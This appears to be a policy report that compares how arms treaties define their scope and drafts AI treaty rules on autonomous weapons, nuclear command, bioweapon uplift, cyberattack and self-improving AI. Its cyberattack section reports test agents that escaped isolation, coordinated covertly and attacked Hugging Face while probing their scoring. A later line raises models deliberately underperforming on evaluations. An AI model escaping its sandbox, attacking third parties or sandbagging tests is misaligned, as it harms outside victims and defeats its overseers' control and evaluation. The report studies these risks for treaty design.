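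## How other arms treaties defined what they covered

Nuclear inspectors can look for a scarce metal, but other arms treaties have had to cover things that are harder to define, including poisons that factories use to make plastic and germs that vaccine laboratories need. Drafters have used four methods, often in combination. They can define what a treaty controls as an object, such as a particular chemical; by its purpose, such as killing people; by a measurable quantity, such as a missile's range; or as a class of activity, such as cloning. The choice affects what inspectors can check and how a state that dislikes the rule is likely to get around it.

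### Chemical weapons: one purpose and three lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, had to ban poison gas without shutting down the chemical industry. It uses a general purpose criterion, a rule that bans something according to its intended purpose instead of listing forbidden items. Article II counts every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the "types and quantities" must be consistent with those purposes. A laboratory could plausibly need a few milligrams of ricin, a plant poison that biologists use in research, but not fifty kilograms.

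The Chemical Weapons Convention permits toxic chemicals for four kinds of purpose: peaceful ones such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel, and law enforcement, including riot control. Any other purpose is illegal. *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, stresses that prohibition is the default, so the ban also covers poisons invented after the negotiations ended.

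An inspectorate cannot visit every place that holds something toxic, so the convention also has three lists, called Schedules, which determine what companies must report and what inspectors may visit. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains the differences:

- Schedule 1 chemicals have few peaceful uses, if any. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total.
- Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is an ingredient of both mustard gas and water-based inks.
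- Schedule 3 chemicals are ones that industry uses widely. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide were both weapons once, and manufacturers now use them to make plastics.

The rows below concern a site with three plants that make phosgene. The first row follows an example in the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for companies, and the other two continue the example with invented figures.

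| Year | Output of the three plants | What the site must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 5 + 6 = 21 tonnes | Nothing, because the total is below 30 tonnes |
| 2 | 20 + 15 + 10 = 45 tonnes | Declare its location, its plants, its purposes and its rough output |
| 3 | 120 + 80 + 60 = 260 tonnes | Make the same declaration, and admit inspectors if the OPCW selects it, because the total is above 200 tonnes |

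The convention's inspection rules are in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The OPCW chooses Schedule 3 sites partly at random, gives at least 120 hours' notice and normally stays for no more than 24 hours. Inspectors compare the plants with the declaration and look especially for any sign of a Schedule 1 chemical. They can examine the pipes that feed the reaction vessel, the control equipment and the waste, and they can take samples.

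Such inspections are rare. A country with 100 declared sites, including those that make unlisted organic chemicals, can receive at most eight a year (three, plus 5 per cent of 100). If all 100 sites were large enough to inspect, each would be inspected less than once every twelve years on average.

The 30-tonne figure determines who has to fill in forms and admit inspectors. Whether someone has broken the law depends on the criterion, which applies to any amount. If the owner made one kilogram of phosgene for a terrorist in year 1, that kilogram would be a chemical weapon.

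### Poisons that are missing from the lists

Chlorine is not on any of the Schedules. The world produces more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, which would make any inspection scheme impossible, according to The Trench. The negotiators also doubted that anyone would choose it as a weapon again after the First World War, but OPCW (2022) found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used an industrial chlorine cylinder as a weapon in Kafr Zeita, Syria, in 2016. The treaty bans such use even though it does not list chlorine.

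The lists can also fall behind the development of new chemical weapons. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, notes that they did not change from 1997 until June 2020, despite published claims that Soviet scientists had worked on novichoks, nerve agents more toxic than those on Schedule 1. Members added some novichoks only after an attack with one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Two months after the additions took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an agent that resembled the new entries but was not among them, according to Meduza's *OPCW confirms that Navalny was poisoned with a toxin resembling Novichok* (2020).

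Navalny survived, but died in a Russian prison in 2024. Two years later, five European governments announced that they had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. The British foreign ministry's *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (FCDO, 2026) accuses Russia of breaking both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions. Russia denied this, and its envoy to the OPCW argued that epibatidine, which is not on any Schedule, was outside the organisation's mandate. In Meduza's *Why did Russia kill Navalny with a lethal frog toxin?* (2026), Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory, replies that the criterion covers any toxic chemical.

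Blum has the better legal argument, because the convention's annex on chemicals states that the Schedules do not define chemical weapons. But the lists gave the envoy a basis for an argument, and The Trench had already said in 2018 that Russia tends to emphasise the lists over the criterion. A drafter who combines a criterion with a list should probably state in the treaty's opening articles that nothing is legal merely because it is missing from the list.

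The permitted purposes also cause disputes. Police may use tear gas against a riot, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare. In its November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the United Kingdom's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero told the OPCW's members that a Ukrainian investigation had shown Russian forces using riot control agents on the battlefield. Chemical analysis of the gas cannot show whether its use was lawful, so investigators also have to establish who released it and why.

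Syria's hidden stocks were a different kind of failure, because nobody doubted that the convention covered these weapons. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that Syria's former government declared 26 sites, and that information given to the OPCW suggests more than 100 others may have been involved. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OPCW staff, with help from the new government, found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons. As with Iraq's secret uranium programme, the inspectors had mostly depended on what the government chose to declare.

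### Biological weapons: a purpose without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, uses a similar criterion. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans equipment designed to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict" (quoted in Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*). The convention has no Schedules, tonnages or inspectorate.

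Purpose is particularly hard to check in biology. Both vaccine researchers and weapon makers need live anthrax for their work. Quantities are also weaker evidence of purpose than they are in chemistry, because someone with one vial of bacteria can grow a large stock in days.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly broke it. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially worked on medicines and vaccines, but where thousands of staff developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States suspected the real cause but had no right to send inspectors. As Wasil and colleagues recount, it took defectors to expose the programme.

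The Biological Weapons Convention plainly banned anthrax bombs, so a more precise definition would not have helped. The convention lacked inspectors with the right to enter the institutes. Negotiators worked on an inspection scheme until 2001, when the United States rejected their draft, partly to protect companies' commercial secrets. In December 2022, after about 20 years of standstill, members agreed to set up an expert group whose tasks would include considering possible forms of verification (Tiroler Tageszeitung, *Einigung auf Expertengruppe zur Stärkung der Biowaffenkonvention*).

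Blum calls the biological convention "weaker" because it has no organisation to implement it. This still matters in cases such as Navalny's. Epibatidine is both a chemical and a toxin, so both conventions apply. The five governments could write to the head of the OPCW about the chemical convention, but a formal complaint under the biological one goes to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

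### Battleships: building up to the number

Weight and gun size are much easier to agree on than intentions. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total weight of each country's capital ships, such as battleships, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It defined a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a bore wider than 8 inches.

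The treaty had no provision for inspectors, and for a while they were hardly necessary, because a battleship takes years to build in a dockyard that foreign attachés can watch. The navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships and built very few new battleships for more than a decade.

They built cruisers instead, because the treaty did not limit how many each country could have. All five navies began launching cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, the largest warships that did not count as capital ships. A conference in 1927 failed to stop this. In 1930 the three largest navies agreed in London to limit cruisers with guns wider than 6.1 inches, and Japan then built cruisers with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches. It replaced those guns with 8-inch ones after leaving the treaties.

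The definition of an aircraft carrier had a similar gap. A ship under 10,000 tons did not legally count as a carrier, so Japan planned one, the *Ryūjō*, at about 8,000 tons. The London treaty later closed the gap. Some governments also lied about weight. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* docked at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British found that it weighed well over the 10,000 tons Italy had declared.

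Numerical limits can still be useful to a drafter. The treaty did not end the naval race, but it made the race less expensive, because cruisers were cheaper and less powerful than battleships. The more serious problem was that its tightest limits applied to battleships, which were about to matter less. By the Second World War, aircraft carriers were the decisive ships in the main Pacific battles.

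### Missiles: who measures the range?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further and abolished a whole class of weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, whether the warheads were nuclear or conventional. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet.

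A limit of zero is easier to check than a limit of 500, because a single missile is a violation and inspectors do not have to count the rest. Telling missiles apart was still sometimes difficult. The first stage of a permitted Soviet intercontinental missile looked very like that of the banned SS-20, so the INF Treaty let American inspectors keep a permanent watch outside the factory at Votkinsk, where they could X-ray the canisters leaving it.

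Range was harder to define, because nobody can see it by looking at a missile. The negotiators defined a ballistic missile's range as the longest distance at which a state had tested it, and a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before it ran out of fuel. They also allowed states to test sea-launched and air-launched cruise missiles from a fixed launcher on land, since those missiles were legal.

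In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. In 2018 American intelligence officials said they thought Russia had hidden the violation by firing the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a prohibited range. Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 km, and in January 2019 it displayed a launch canister. American officials did not attend, because they could not tell how far the missile flies by looking at its canister. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

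The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect had expired in 2001, so when the dispute began, neither side could use the treaty to visit the other's factories. A drafter should make inspections last as long as the rule they support, and state who may measure the quantity and how.

The treaty also did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, and both countries kept missiles of similar range there. Russia reportedly tested a ballistic missile, the RS-26, once at slightly more than 5,500 km, which made it an intercontinental missile outside the treaty's limits, and then at about 2,000 km. China, which had never joined the treaty, built up a large force of ground-launched missiles. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missiles would have violated the treaty had it been a member.

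### Cloning: a dispute about where the activity ends

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against human reproductive cloning (creating a baby with the same genes as an existing person). They had reason to expect quick agreement, because hardly any government wanted to allow such cloning.

The difficulty was that reproductive cloning shares its first steps with therapeutic cloning, a kind of medical research. In both, a scientist puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg and starts the egg developing as an embryo. In reproductive cloning, someone then implants the embryo in a womb. In therapeutic cloning, researchers hoping to treat disease take stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it.

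France and Germany wanted to prohibit only reproductive cloning. The United States, Costa Rica and many others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research. They objected to destroying embryos, and argued that a narrower ban would be hard to enforce once laboratories had stocks of cloned embryos. Belgium proposed a compromise that would have banned reproductive cloning and let each state decide whether to ban, suspend or regulate research cloning. Neither side had enough support to get its treaty. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question, and a year later it settled for a declaration instead of a treaty.

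The declaration called on states to ban every kind of human cloning in so far as it was "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". On 8 March 2005 the Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Another 36 members were absent, so fewer than half of the 191 members voted for it.

Few states outside the majority were satisfied with the wording. Britain feared that "human life" could imply a total ban, and said the declaration was not binding and would not change its policy. South Africa's representative called the language deliberately ambiguous. Norway prohibited both kinds of cloning at home but voted against the text because it did not command consensus. Singapore's representative said that there was still unanimity against reproductive cloning and that others had "hijacked" the initiative. Costa Rica's representative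 blamed a small group of states that had rejected any reference to human life.

This case is discouraging for supporters of a narrow mandate. Almost every state supported the narrow ban, but those that wanted a wider one would not accept it on its own, probably because they thought it would make other kinds of cloning look acceptable. A clause stating that the treaty neither approves nor forbids other uses might reassure some governments. It might not have been enough here, since Belgium's compromise failed even though it left states free to ban all cloning.

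### Combining the methods in an AI treaty

A drafter could try all four methods on the same AI rule, such as one to control the training of very capable models. The wordings below are invented.

| Method | Possible wording | What inspectors could check | How someone might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "Data centres that contain chips on the attached list" | Sales records and the chips themselves | Use a new chip that is not on the list |
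| Purpose | "Training intended to produce a weapon" | Plans, emails and the finished model, if they can get them | Describe the work as defensive |
| Measurable quantity | "Training that uses more than 10^26 FLOP" | Computer logs and electricity use | Stop just below the figure and improve the model in other ways |
| Class of activity | "Training general-purpose models" | Staff, data and research plans | Argue that the model is specialised |

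Rules based on purpose suit deliberate misuse, so the rules on weapons can borrow a lot from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They are much less useful against accidents, because a company that loses control of an AI system will usually have intended something ordinary, such as a system that programs better, and a ban on dangerous intentions would not cover it. Rules on systems that escape control or improve themselves therefore have to depend mostly on quantities or activities, even though developers will work up to the limit.

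A treaty can set different thresholds for different obligations. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires reports above 30 tonnes and allows inspections above 200, and an AI treaty could likewise require reports of training above 10^25 FLOP and inspections above 10^26. A ban on models intended for terrorism would apply to models of any size. Developers would then gain less by staying just under a threshold, since a smaller project could still be illegal.

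A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It combines three of the methods: thresholds in FLOP for training, a minimum size for the computer clusters it covers, and boundaries for restricted research. A developer who stayed under one limit might therefore still exceed another. But each extra definition gives governments something else to dispute, and the boundary of "restricted research" could cause the sort of argument that ended the cloning talks.

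Before settling on any wording, a drafter should ask what the parties would build if they obeyed it exactly. Under the Washington treaty, they built cruisers, which they could accept. If a limit on large training runs led companies to make many small models for particular jobs, that might be an improvement. But if companies trained a model up to the limit and then used far more compute running it to design its successor, they could comply with the treaty while creating the danger it was meant to prevent.

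## Writing the rules on weapons

A treaty chapter on weapons would have to deal with four problems that have little in common. An autonomous drone is military hardware, while a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches concerns how armies make decisions. An ordinary chatbot might help someone make a virus, and a cyberattack can begin inside a company's own test. Each problem needs its own rule, and a new AI body would have much more to do on some than on others.

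### Autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members have been discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) for more than a decade. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts (GGE), chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tried to outline what a set of rules might contain.

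GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. The weapon need not look like a robot or contain any AI. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone would fall outside the definition if its pilot identified, selected and engaged the target.

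Governments have argued over almost every word, because each word moves the boundary:

- "Identify": a weapon counts only if it performs every listed task by itself, so each extra verb lets some weapons escape. A 2025 draft had only "select and engage", as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes. The chair had restored "identify" by January 2026, according to Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.
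- "Select": Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* treats this as the core of the definition, because it separates autonomous weapons from software that recommends targets to a person. The difference shrinks if an officer has ten seconds to accept each recommendation.
- "Functionally integrated": Israel found this phrase ambiguous and possibly too broad, according to an automatic UN transcript. If a computer in a truck picks targets for a drone that another unit launched, governments could dispute whether the two form one weapon.
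- "Is capable of": by the last session the definition covered any weapon with these capabilities. In den Bosch put on record that the weapon's primary function and its designers' purpose make no difference, according to another automatic UN transcript. A ship's defensive gun with an automatic mode would therefore seem to count even while its crew aims it by hand.

In den Bosch also explained that a weapon falls outside the definition when a human selects the target, as when officers pick out a particular formation of tanks and send a missile against it. If they instead send the missile to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the missile selects the target.

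A wide definition is tolerable because most of the weapons it covers would stay legal. Under the "two-tier" approach, states would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The December draft bans weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use lawfully. It also bans any use whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. For the other weapons, states should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that someone can switch the weapon off and that it cannot significantly change its own mission by learning during use.

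The upper tier adds little, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes those laws, proposed two additions in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). States would ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, and would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This limit would rule out targets whose use can change, such as a bus that carried soldiers in the morning but may be full of civilians by the time a weapon strikes it. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not seriously endanger civilians, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender.

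A ban on targeting people would be clearer than a ban on "uncontrollable" weapons, because engineers can check which target profiles a weapon's software contains. But an army could replace that software afterward.

The experts adopted their final report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States had insisted on changes, and the text no longer refers to design and development or to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The loss of "design and development" matters a lot because a rule that applies only to use takes effect on the battlefield, where outsiders can check very little.

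States then had to decide in November whether to turn the report into a treaty. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding rules. Halfway through the CCW's Review Conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The CCW decides by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop a proposal. Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

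The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate such a treaty.

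A better definition would not change the US or Russian position, because neither country objects mainly to the wording. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of these weapons. According to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia sees "no convincing arguments" for new restrictions and thinks each state should decide how to exercise human control.

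Supporters could negotiate without them. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for an instrument, and the Assembly does not need consensus. Governments took a similar route in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty after disappointing talks under the CCW. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty made mines much less acceptable elsewhere.

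A new AI body could advise the CCW on technical questions, such as how to test whether a weapon stays within its set area. Work on the rule itself should stay in Geneva at least until the two-year mandate runs out.

### Nuclear command

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed, in the White House's words as quoted by Asia Financial, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Robert Daly of the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, said in CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi* that the principle might sound obvious, but that this was the two countries' first nuclear agreement of its kind.

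The promise fits into one sentence because it doesn't need a list of equipment, a threshold or an exemption for civilian industry. A treaty rule could be almost as short: no party shall launch a nuclear weapon unless an authorised person has decided to do so.

The terms "human control" and "decision" are hard to define. Suppose that software reports an incoming attack, recommends one response and gives the president six minutes to accept it. The president decides, but knows only what the software has reported. Or suppose that a leader signs an order in peacetime telling a computer to retaliate if the capital is destroyed. A human made that decision too, perhaps years before the launch. The Soviet Union built something close to this, called Perimeter, which could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it had lost contact with the leadership.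 Those officers still had to act, so even Perimeter might have satisfied the 2024 wording. A drafter could make the wording stricter by requiring a person to decide after the alarm, with a real opportunity to refuse.

Inspectors would have very little to examine. Launch procedures are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and a rival that understood them might learn how to disrupt them. Watching an exercise shows only what the officers did in that exercise. The army could install different software after an inspection, and the change would leave nothing like the uranium traces that inspectors can swab from a wall. Inspectors might have no solid proof of a violation until a missile had been launched.

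The understanding reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 covers more than nuclear weapons and is even less precise. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in three ways in a single interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. An interceptor that shoots down drones by itself would break a rule covering any military decision, but probably not one covering only major actions. If a general approved an invasion and AI then chose a thousand targets a day, the army would still have complied with the rule about beginning an operation.

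"Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since someone who only watches a screen is involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the arrangement. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

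Russia made neither promise, although in 2024 it had about as many deployed nuclear warheads as the United States. It did join the other two in Shenzhen to declare that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). A drafter might begin by asking the same three leaders to add a sentence on human control to that declaration.

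No organisation checks any of this now, and the planned US-China dialogue on AI would include only two of the nuclear powers. A new body could collect a declaration from each nuclear state on which steps before a launch require a person, and call the states together after a false alarm. It could not verify the declarations this way, but diplomats could usefully ask about one that had changed or that contradicted an army's published doctrine.

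### Help with biological and chemical weapons

The existing treaties on these weapons rely largely on the general purpose criterion, which judges materials by their intended use. That works badly for AI, because a company may train a chatbot for students and programmers, and a customer it doesn't know may use it to make a poison. There may also be no arsenal. The rule therefore has to apply to what a model can do. It would forbid developers from releasing a model that gives people substantial help in making such a weapon, unless safeguards withhold that help.

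Governments and companies would fight over what "substantial help" means, and the evidence for it depends on how researchers measure help. According to the report that the ICT4Peace Foundation republished, non-experts using advanced models can write laboratory protocols approaching expert quality, but someone still has to carry them out.

Hong and colleagues tested that step in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. One group could use large language models, while the other had only the internet. The researchers did not know who was in which group.

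| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in completing the sequence was four people against five, so we can learn almost nothing from it. The difference in growing cells was larger but narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group did better at four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a lot of help).

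This result is somewhat reassuring about novices in mid-2025. But a rough calculation from the completion figures suggests that AI could still have raised the completion rate by about six percentage points, nearly doubling it. The models have also improved a great deal since then, and the trial did not study trained scientists, who might gain more from AI because they can already do the practical work.

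Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a safety report of the kind AI companies publish with new models, separates known from novel weapons. For known weapons, the company asks whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make one that already exists. For novel weapons, it asks whether a model could help expert teams to create one that might do far more damage than past catastrophes. A treaty should also separate the two, because they involve different people and different tests. Examiners can compare a model's answers about a known weapon with what specialists already know. They have no such reference for a novel weapon, and no responsible tester would build the weapon to find out whether the design worked. Experts would have to judge from related, harmless tasks, and they would often disagree.

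Governments could still learn a lot from a shared testing standard. If every laboratory used the same tasks, gave the model the same tools and time, and recruited a comparison group without AI, governments could tell whether one model helped more than another. They could also see whether a model's safeguards had survived a set number of hours of attack by specialists. States with no laboratory of their own would benefit too. The ICT4Peace Foundation describes a proposal for such states to use their purchasing power, market size and minerals to keep out dangerous models. They would need reliable test results to identify those models.

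Meeting the standard would not prove that a model was safe. Testers may fail to draw out an ability that somebody else discovers later, and the model may deliberately underperform. Large trials are also slow and expensive. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 5 to 10 per cent, researchers would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A company that releases a model every few months will not wait for a trial of that size each time, so most decisions will rely on quicker written tests, and it is uncertain how well these predict performance in a real laboratory.

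The chemical weapons inspectorate has no authority over AI models, the biological weapons convention has no inspectors, and national institutes mostly test what companies give them. A new body could add a common standard and a confidential place to compare results. It would have to guard the test material closely, because a published list of the most dangerous questions and their answers would help an attacker.

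### Cyberattack and the Hugging Face incident

A narrow rule on cyberattack would forbid anyone to release or run AI systems that can carry out seriously damaging attacks on their own, unless controls prevent such attacks. The terms "seriously damaging" and "on their own" are disputed, and each government can present its own capability as defensive. Bessent, for instance, defended the American lead in AI as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said attackers were using.

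The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why a drafter should treat cyberattack as more than a weapons issue. The company announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, whose hacking skills it had been testing in an environment that should have kept them isolated.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated at the end of August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to work out how the test scored them. No one at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face.

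For the first few days, this was a cyberattack by an unknown intruder. OpenAI's discovery showed that it was also a loss of control, although the damage to Hugging Face was the same. If an intelligence agency had ordered the same actions, everyone would have called them a use of a cyber weapon. A clause limited to intentional attacks would not have covered the event, because OpenAI intended a test, while one limited to systems that escape their operators would not cover the agency's attack.

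A drafter can avoid the gap by defining a reportable incident in terms of what happened, such as an AI system entering a computer network without the network owner's permission and causing harm above a stated level. The victim could then report it at once, and investigators could decide later whether the cause was malice, carelessness or a system acting beyond its instructions. If the treaty has separate chapters on weapons and loss of control, one report should count under both.

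UN members already discuss rules for state conduct in cyberspace, and in July 2025 a working group was settling the details of a permanent forum for these talks (Digital Watch, *Agenda item 5*, 2025). Police also cooperate under cybercrime treaties. Neither arrangement includes testing AI models before release. A new body could test them, or check that national institutes did, and keep the register of incidents.

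### A clause and three systems

The rule on biological and chemical weapons is the one that a new body would most clearly have to write for itself. A first attempt might be:

> Each Party shall prohibit the release of any AI model that can help a person to make a biological or chemical weapon.

It looks strict and clear. Three invented systems show otherwise.

Larch is a general chatbot that runs on its developer's servers. The underlying model is capable enough to be dangerous, but safeguards block nearly all harmful requests. The developer would say that Larch as sold cannot help anyone make a weapon, while a rival government would reply that the underlying model can. The clause does not specify whether "the model" includes the safeguards.

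Finch is a small specialised model that a university wants to publish for vaccine research. It would not help an amateur make a weapon, but it might save a trained team some weeks of work on one. Since a scientist is "a person" and saving a few weeks counts as help, the clause bans Finch along with a lot of ordinary scientific software, so countries with vaccine industries would refuse to sign.

Heron, the most dangerous of the three, belongs to a defence laboratory that uses it to predict what poisons an enemy might invent. Nobody has released it, so the clause does not cover it, even though a thief could copy it overnight.

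A revised version has to deal with all three:

1. No Party shall allow a developer to give others access to an AI model above a threshold in Annex A, unless safeguards that meet Annex B withhold the dangerous help.
2. Testers shall measure a model's help against what similar people can achieve with public sources and no AI. Annex A shall set separate thresholds for untrained people and for trained teams.
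3. Testers shall disregard any safeguard that a user could remove.
4. A Party that has a model above either threshold on its territory, for whatever purpose, shall declare it and see that its holder protects it from theft.
5. No Party shall allow anyone to use any model to make such a weapon, whatever the model's test results.

| System | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Larch | Unclear | Legal while its safeguards pass, but its home state must declare it |
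| Finch | Banned | Legal if it gives trained teams less help than the threshold |
| Heron | Outside the rule | Legal for defence, but its owner must declare and guard it |

The words "and no AI" in paragraph 2 prevent a gradual increase in risk. If testers compared each new model with the models already on the market, every release might add only a little help, and after ten releases the total could be large even though no single model had crossed the threshold. However, the wording may require a developer to withhold a model that is no more dangerous than one anybody can already download.

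Paragraph 3 sets stricter rules for models with published weights than for those kept on a company's servers, because anyone who has the weights can usually train the safeguards away. Companies and countries that favour open models would object, with some reason, that this gives an advantage to firms that keep their models closed. But models with published weights do carry more risk, and the paragraph does not apply to open models below the thresholds.

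The revision moves most of the argument into the annexes. The outcome for Finch depends on how many weeks of saved work count as too many, and no evidence points to an obvious number. The outcome for Heron depends on states being honest, because a state can choose not to declare a secret model.

### Should military AI stay out?

Heron's more general objection is that a treaty should leave out military AI altogether, because the great powers will not let anyone inspect it and a rule without inspection is useless or even harmful. The UN's scientific panel and its Dialogue on AI already exclude military AI. In the September talks, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data, even though the report was not binding. A state that kept an unverified rule might also end up weaker than a rival that cheated, as the Soviet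 Union did on biological weapons.

Some rules work without inspectors. The CCW's members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, gave nobody the right to check compliance, and have largely kept to the ban. But armies had less use for these lasers than they have for autonomous drones. The precedent is therefore more encouraging for rules on nuclear command than for rules on drones, because a state that cheated on nuclear command would gain little advantage that it could safely use.

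A complete exclusion would also create the same loophole as an exemption for national security uses. Armies often buy the same general-purpose models as everyone else, so the body could test the commercial version at the company without entering a military base. But it would not see how the army changed the model afterwards.

The objection is therefore strong for battlefield weapons, which a new body should leave to the CCW, and much weaker for rules about what a model can do. These rules should apply to every owner, with military sites exempt from routine visits if states won't sign otherwise. A defence ministry could still hide a model like Heron, but doing so would break the treaty.

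## Writing the rule on AI systems that improve AI

The weapons rules concern things most governments already want to prevent, but a rule on automated AI research would apply to everyday work inside AI companies, such as writing code and running experiments, because of what that work might lead to. A White House national security memorandum on AI and the EU's AI Act both mention this danger, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, but neither sets a limit on it.

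### How the loop works

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a detailed account of the danger. (R&D is research and development.) Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. By an intelligence explosion they mean that AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. The loop they describe goes like this:

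1. A company uses AI systems to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for its research.
2. This work produces better training methods, so the same chips yield a more capable model.
3. The company puts the new model to work on its research almost immediately.
4. The new model finds the next improvements faster than the old one did.

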